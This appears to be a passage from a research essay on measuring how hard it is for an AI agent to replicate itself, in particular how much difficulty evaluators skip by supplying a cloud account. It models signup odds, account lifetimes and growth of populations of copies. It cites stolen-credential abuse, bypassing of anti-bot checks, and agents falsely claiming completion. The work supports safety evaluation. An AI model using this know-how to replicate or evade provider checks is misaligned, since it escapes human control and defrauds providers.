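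An account may be suspended before it gets much use of a GPU. AWS can take up to 48 hours to answer a quota request, so an account that lasts three days might spend two of them waiting, and one that lasts a day might never run a large model. Latitude.sh can limit its losses without detecting fraud, because its $100 spending cap for new hourly customers would buy only two to four days of an A100 at Palisade's prices. These are published rules, though, and nobody seems to have measured how often fraudulent customers get a GPU quota or how long they keep it. Those measurements would help settle the argument more than any of the prices above.

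How much a short account lifetime matters also depends on what the account is used for. Richard Hummel of the network security company Netscout, speaking about people who send attack traffic, told Krebs on Security that attackers who get a cloud account for even an hour have "already done their damage". Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to copy themselves, so a replicating agent could finish within the hour, but it would have little time left for anything else. The population would shrink unless each copy set up at least one successor before its account closed.

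### What a stolen account yields

A stolen account can be worth far more than a new one. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and the incident response firm Mandiant, describes criminals who use stolen credentials to run language models at a company's expense, and reports that some victims lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day. The highest figure in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) is $1 million.

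One day of that abuse cost a victim more than 500 times the $190 that PurpleUrchin left unpaid on one of its largest accounts. At Palisade's prices, $100,000 would rent roughly 1,000 to 1,700 H100s for a day. But the thieves were querying models that somebody else was already running, so the figures apply most directly to agents that reach their model through an API. An agent that has to install its own weights would be limited by the victim's GPU quota, which might allow far fewer machines.

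These are also the cases where the victim lost enough to call in specialists, so a typical theft is presumably much smaller. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) found asking prices of $1 to $30 for access to a stolen online account, though few of those accounts would have included access to a company's cloud budget.

A large bill can also alert a company that its key has been stolen. A company with a spending alert can revoke the key the same day, while one that waits for the monthly invoice may leave it working for weeks. Until the company revokes the key, the thief has much the same start that Anthropic gave its test agents with funded and approved AWS accounts. Those tests therefore imitate a stolen account better than one an agent opened itself.

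## How to measure the difficulty that was skipped

How much of the difficulty of replication a supplied account skips depends on how "share of the difficulty" is defined, so better figures on prices and lifetimes wouldn't settle the question. With the same agent and the same websites, the share can be 85 per cent under one reasonable definition and 14 per cent under another. The calculations below show why, using invented inputs.

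### One attempt

Let p be an agent's chance of opening a usable account, and r its chance of finishing the rest of the task once it has one. Its chance of completing the whole task is p × r, while a test with a supplied account measures only r. If p is 0.05 and r is 0.6, the agent would pass such a test 60 per cent of the time but complete the whole task only 3 per cent of the time.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so that each stage gets a share of the total. The skipped share is

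ln p / (ln p + ln r)

which comes to about 85 per cent here. It may help to think in halvings. Signup cuts the chance of success in half about 4.3 times, and everything after it does so only 0.7 times.

The share depends on r as much as on p. With p still at 0.05, it is 57 per cent if r is 0.1 and 98 per cent if r is 0.95. As models get better at installing software, signup's share of the difficulty rises even if no website changes its checks, so signup could have been a minor obstacle in 2023 and be the main one now.

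Strictly, r should be the agent's chance with an account it opened itself, which may have a lower GPU quota than one the evaluator supplies. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for any test that starts an agent partway through a task. Such a test can't show whether its prepared starting point is at least as favourable as the one the agent would reach alone.

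Multiplying averages can also mislead when runs that do well at one stage tend to do well at the others, as *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out. Suppose that in half of all runs the agent has a 10 per cent chance at signup and a 90 per cent chance at the rest, and in the other half it has no chance at signup and a 30 per cent chance at the rest. The averages are still 5 per cent and 60 per cent, which multiply to 3 per cent, but the agent completes the whole task 4.5 per cent of the time.

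### Many attempts

A real agent could keep applying. If each application has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 is approved is 1 − 0.95^50, or 0.92, and the skipped share falls to about 14 per cent. This assumes that earlier refusals don't make later ones more likely, that applying takes no time or money, and that the agent gets only one try at the rest of the task.

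Now suppose that half of all runs meet a check that no retry can pass, such as a demand for a passport, and that in the other half the agent has a 10 per cent chance of success on each try. Across all runs, its chance of success on the first try is 5 per cent, as before. But its chance of succeeding within 50 tries is only about 50 per cent, more tries can't raise it above that, and the skipped share is about 58 per cent. The two situations look the same in a test that records only one signup attempt per run.

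| Invented case | Chance of an account | Chance of finishing the rest | Skipped share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try at each stage | 0.05 | 0.6 | 85 per cent |
| 50 independent tries at signup | 0.92 | 0.6 | 14 per cent |
| 50 tries at signup, half of runs permanently blocked | 0.50 | 0.6 | 58 per cent |
| 50 independent tries at signup, three at the rest | 0.92 | 0.94 | 55 per cent |

The last row shows how much the 14 per cent depends on letting the agent retry one stage and not the other.

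Evidence from coding tasks suggests that retries are far from independent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks, with an overall success rate of 19.5 per cent. If every run had independently had a 19.5 per cent chance of success, the agent would have failed all eight runs on about 23 tasks and passed all eight on none. It actually failed all eight on 83 tasks and passed all eight on 10. Signup may be similar at a single provider, since an agent without a passport still won't have one on the next try. But an agent can also apply to a different provider, which changes the problem far more than rerunning the same coding task does.

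It also matters what the agent loses when it fails after signup. Suppose again that it makes up to 50 independent signup attempts at 5 per cent each:

- if it stops after one failed installation, it completes the whole task 55 per cent of the time;
- if a failed installation costs it the account and it has to sign up again, 78 per cent;
- if it keeps the account and can retry the installation until it works, 92 per cent.

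Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how much the interpretation of a real result can depend on whether a model keeps its progress after a failure. In Google DeepMind's 2024 replication suite, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of the four steps of a task called "Implement paper". On certain assumptions, 40 failures imply with 97.5 per cent confidence that a model has at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing within 185 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step. One of those assumptions is that every failure sends the model back to the start. If the model keeps the steps it has completed, the same limit applies to only 10 attempts. An account that stays open after a failed installation is a completed step, so an unbroken record of failures is less reassuring if providers are slow to close accounts.

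Difficulty can also be measured as cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article about evaluating AI models' hacking abilities, recommends reporting a cost measure alongside the success rate. If a signup attempt costs $2 and an installation attempt costs $20, the agent in these examples spends an average of $40 to get an account and $33 to complete the installation, so signup accounts for 55 per cent of the total. If the agent also needs a new account after each failed installation, signup's share rises to 67 per cent.

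### Keeping the accounts

The calculations so far treat success as one account with one working copy. A population of copies must also replace the accounts it loses. Suppose each copy needs one account and loses it after *T* days. Until then, it opens *a* new accounts per day, each of which gets a working copy. Each copy then leaves *a* × *T* successors, so the population grows only when *a* × *T* exceeds 1.

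With a = 0.2, or one new account every five days, an account lifetime T of three days gives 0.6 successors per copy, and the population dies out. A lifetime of ten days gives two successors, and the population doubles with each generation. If providers close accounts at random at a steady rate, 1,000 copies would become about 18 after 30 days in the first case and about 20,000 in the second, even though the agents are equally good at signing up in both. A test that supplies an account and leaves it open effectively makes T infinite, so any agent that can replicate at all appears able to grow without limit.

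At the 3 per cent chance from the first example, a copy would need to make nearly seven full attempts a day to reach a = 0.2. That seems feasible if a refusal is instant, but much less feasible if each attempt takes as many hours as Mythos 5 spent on its PyPI account.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a similar equation for populations of agents that acquire computing power by hacking. A population grows when additions exceed losses, which include expiring credentials. When the agents collaborate, their chance of success rises with the size of the population, so a population grows above a threshold size and shrinks below it, even though no individual agent has improved. Copies that share a working signup program might behave this way. Providers may also find it easier to link the accounts of a larger population and close them together, whereas the model assumes that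 the fraction lost stays constant. A test of a single agent doesn't measure either effect.

### The same task with and without an account

The simplest experiment is a paired test in which evaluators give one agent the same task in every run, such as running an open model on a rented GPU for an hour. Half of the runs start with a supplied account and half start at the signup page. Dividing the second group's success rate by the first group's gives an estimate of p. This estimate combines the difficulty of opening an account with the drawbacks of having a new one. To separate the two, the evaluators would need a third group of runs that start with an account the evaluators opened that morning, with default quotas.

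Machine time would cost a few dollars a run. Most of the expense would come from preparing a separate identity and payment method for each signup, getting permission, and closing the accounts afterwards. The evaluators would have to mix the order of the runs, because a provider may become stricter as it sees more applications from the same source.

A modest number of runs would give much more precise estimates of some quantities than of others. Suppose 3 of 100 runs succeed from the signup page, and r is known to be 0.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval for p then runs from about 1 to 14 per cent. This puts the skipped share for one try in a fairly narrow range, from 79 to 90 per cent, but the share after 50 independent tries could be anywhere from almost zero to 64 per cent. Even if every run failed, the agent might still have some chance of success, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework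 for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes for agent tests in general. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success fails 20 times in a row 36 per cent of the time.

Nobody appears to have published a paired test of this kind for replication, and most web benchmarks couldn't easily supply one. *WebHarbor* (2026) counted how often existing benchmarks ask an agent to log in. None of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks requires it, and only one of WebVoyager's 643 instructions and two of AutoWeb-World's 4,322 explicitly ask for it. WebHarbor regularly includes login in its own tasks, but it gives the agent the email address and password. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives the agent a fresh Google login before each task to avoid bot detection.

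The nearest experiment comes from security research. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) gave the same agents the same task with no account, a new account or an established one, 20 times each. Some anti-bot checks admitted only the established account. This is direct evidence that an account supplied by evaluators can get an agent past checks that would otherwise block it. But the researchers used login forms on their own test sites, so the result doesn't give a value of p for a cloud provider.

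Evaluators would also need to decide in advance how to score a blocked run. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) found that some evaluations count a CAPTCHA as a failure while others don't report how they handled it, which skews comparisons between agents. It argues for minimising the effect of such checks, but doing so would defeat the purpose of a replication test.

### Removing one check at a time

A paired test gives one number for everything the account replaced. To find out which check matters, evaluators could run the same signup with all checks in place, then repeat it with one check removed at a time, such as the email code or the phone code. With four checks and 20 runs for each version, that takes 100 runs, while testing every combination takes 320.

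Evaluators can supply what a live website's checks require, even though they can't switch the checks off. They could give the agent a mailbox in one group of runs, add a phone number in the next, and add a payment card in a third. Comparing the groups would show how much each item raises the chance of success, and would separate the difficulty of getting a phone number from that of using one.

Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, ran the closest published experiment. They built several copies of a website with a three-field form, each protected by one anti-bot check or a combination of them, and tested six web agents on them in 16 configurations. One combination included a notice asking bots to stay away, a filter on how the browser identifies itself, a CAPTCHA, and a computational puzzle. All 16 configurations passed the notice,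 the filter and the puzzle on their own, but only four passed the CAPTCHA. The same four passed the full combination, so the CAPTCHA accounted for all of its difficulty.

A second combination, built around Cloudflare's web security protections, stopped six configurations. Five had failed at least one of its parts separately, but the sixth had passed every part. With so few visits behind each result, the sixth configuration's result could be chance. It could also mean that checks an agent can pass separately can stop it when combined.

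*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found such effects on a larger scale in office-style tasks. It tested 16 models on a clean version of each task, versions with one added hazard (such as a software fault or a limit on the agent's authority), and a version with all the hazards combined. In the combined version, 18.9 per cent of the failures did not appear in any of the matching single-hazard runs.

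Removing one check at a time can hide the effect of checks that do the same job. If a phone code and a card check would each stop the same agent, removing only one changes nothing, and both look useless. Evaluators therefore need some runs with only one check present and some with only one missing.

Imitation websites make this measurement practical. *WebPageBench* (2026) offers test sites on which researchers can change one part of the interface at a time and record every event, including an agent's false claims to have finished. Recording those claims would matter in a signup test, because an agent might claim to have created an account that doesn't exist. But the imitation sites that Fayolle and colleagues built had no phone or payment checks, which are the checks that were not bypassed in the PyPI incident.

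### Counting the help an agent needs

If an agent nearly always fails at signup, evaluators can let a person help and record how much help each step took. *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of Google DeepMind's suite, describes a method for this. The agent proposes 16 possible actions, ordered from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first that makes progress. Picking action i counts as log2(i(i+1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the agent's first suggestion and about 8 for its last.

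Each bit is one halving of the chance of success, so dividing the bits for signup by the total would give the share of difficulty that was skipped, on the same log scale as before. The suite also has a separate email setup task.

The method exaggerates difficulty. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared its estimates with how often agents solved a set of tasks, and found that the estimated success rates were consistently too low. One reason is that the method adds one bit for a step even when the agent's first suggestion is right. In a signup with ten routine steps, an agent that needed no help would still get a score of 10 bits, which implies a success rate of about one in a thousand. Because signup forms have many such steps, the method would probably also exaggerate the share of the difficulty that was skipped.

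Højmark and colleagues also tested the simpler method of starting the agent at each stage and multiplying the success rates, as in p × r. They compared estimates from 100 runs per stage with the results of 100 full runs. When they counted any correct final answer as a success, the estimates were too low, and for seven of the ten tasks the true rate lay outside the estimate's confidence interval. Agents had found routes that skipped or reordered the stages. A replicating agent could do the same by breaking into a machine instead of renting one, and p × r would then understate its chance of getting a second copy running.

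Seconds of human time are easier to record than bits, but they can understate the difficulty just as badly. *AgentBay* (2025) describes a system where a person takes over when an agent gets stuck. The agent failed 36 per cent of its attempts at CAPTCHAs, and a person took an average of 15 to 20 seconds to solve them. An evaluator who counted only seconds would conclude that the agent needed almost no help, even though it would have remained stuck without it. A useful log would record what the person provided (a decision, a puzzle solution, a phone number or an identity) as well as how long it took.

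### Signing up with the provider's consent

None of these designs shows how a real provider's screening would treat the agent unless the provider takes part. *ClawBench* (2026) gets close without a formal agreement by having agents use live websites with invented user profiles, but it blocks the final irreversible request. In a signup test, the provider would never receive the application, so it would never accept or refuse it.

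In a test run with the provider's consent, the evaluators and the provider would agree on a number of applications and a spending limit. The provider would supply test phone numbers and payment cards that its systems treat as ordinary ones. When one check refused an application, the provider could also record what each later check would have decided. This would produce most of the results of a step-removal test without weakening the provider's real defences.

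The same test could measure how long accounts last. The evaluators would let the agent use the accounts it opened, and the provider would run its normal monitoring and record when and why it closed each account. If none closed early, keeping 30 accounts running with one A100 each for 30 days would cost about $22,000 to $43,000 at the prices Palisade gives. Staff time and legal work would probably cost more than the computing.

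No provider appears to have published such a test. A provider could keep its rules secret and still publish the share of applications rejected at each type of check and how long accounts lasted on average. The results would apply only to that provider. Using test identities would also leave some uncertainty, because a real agent might use stolen or borrowed identities, whose history could make the provider more or less suspicious.
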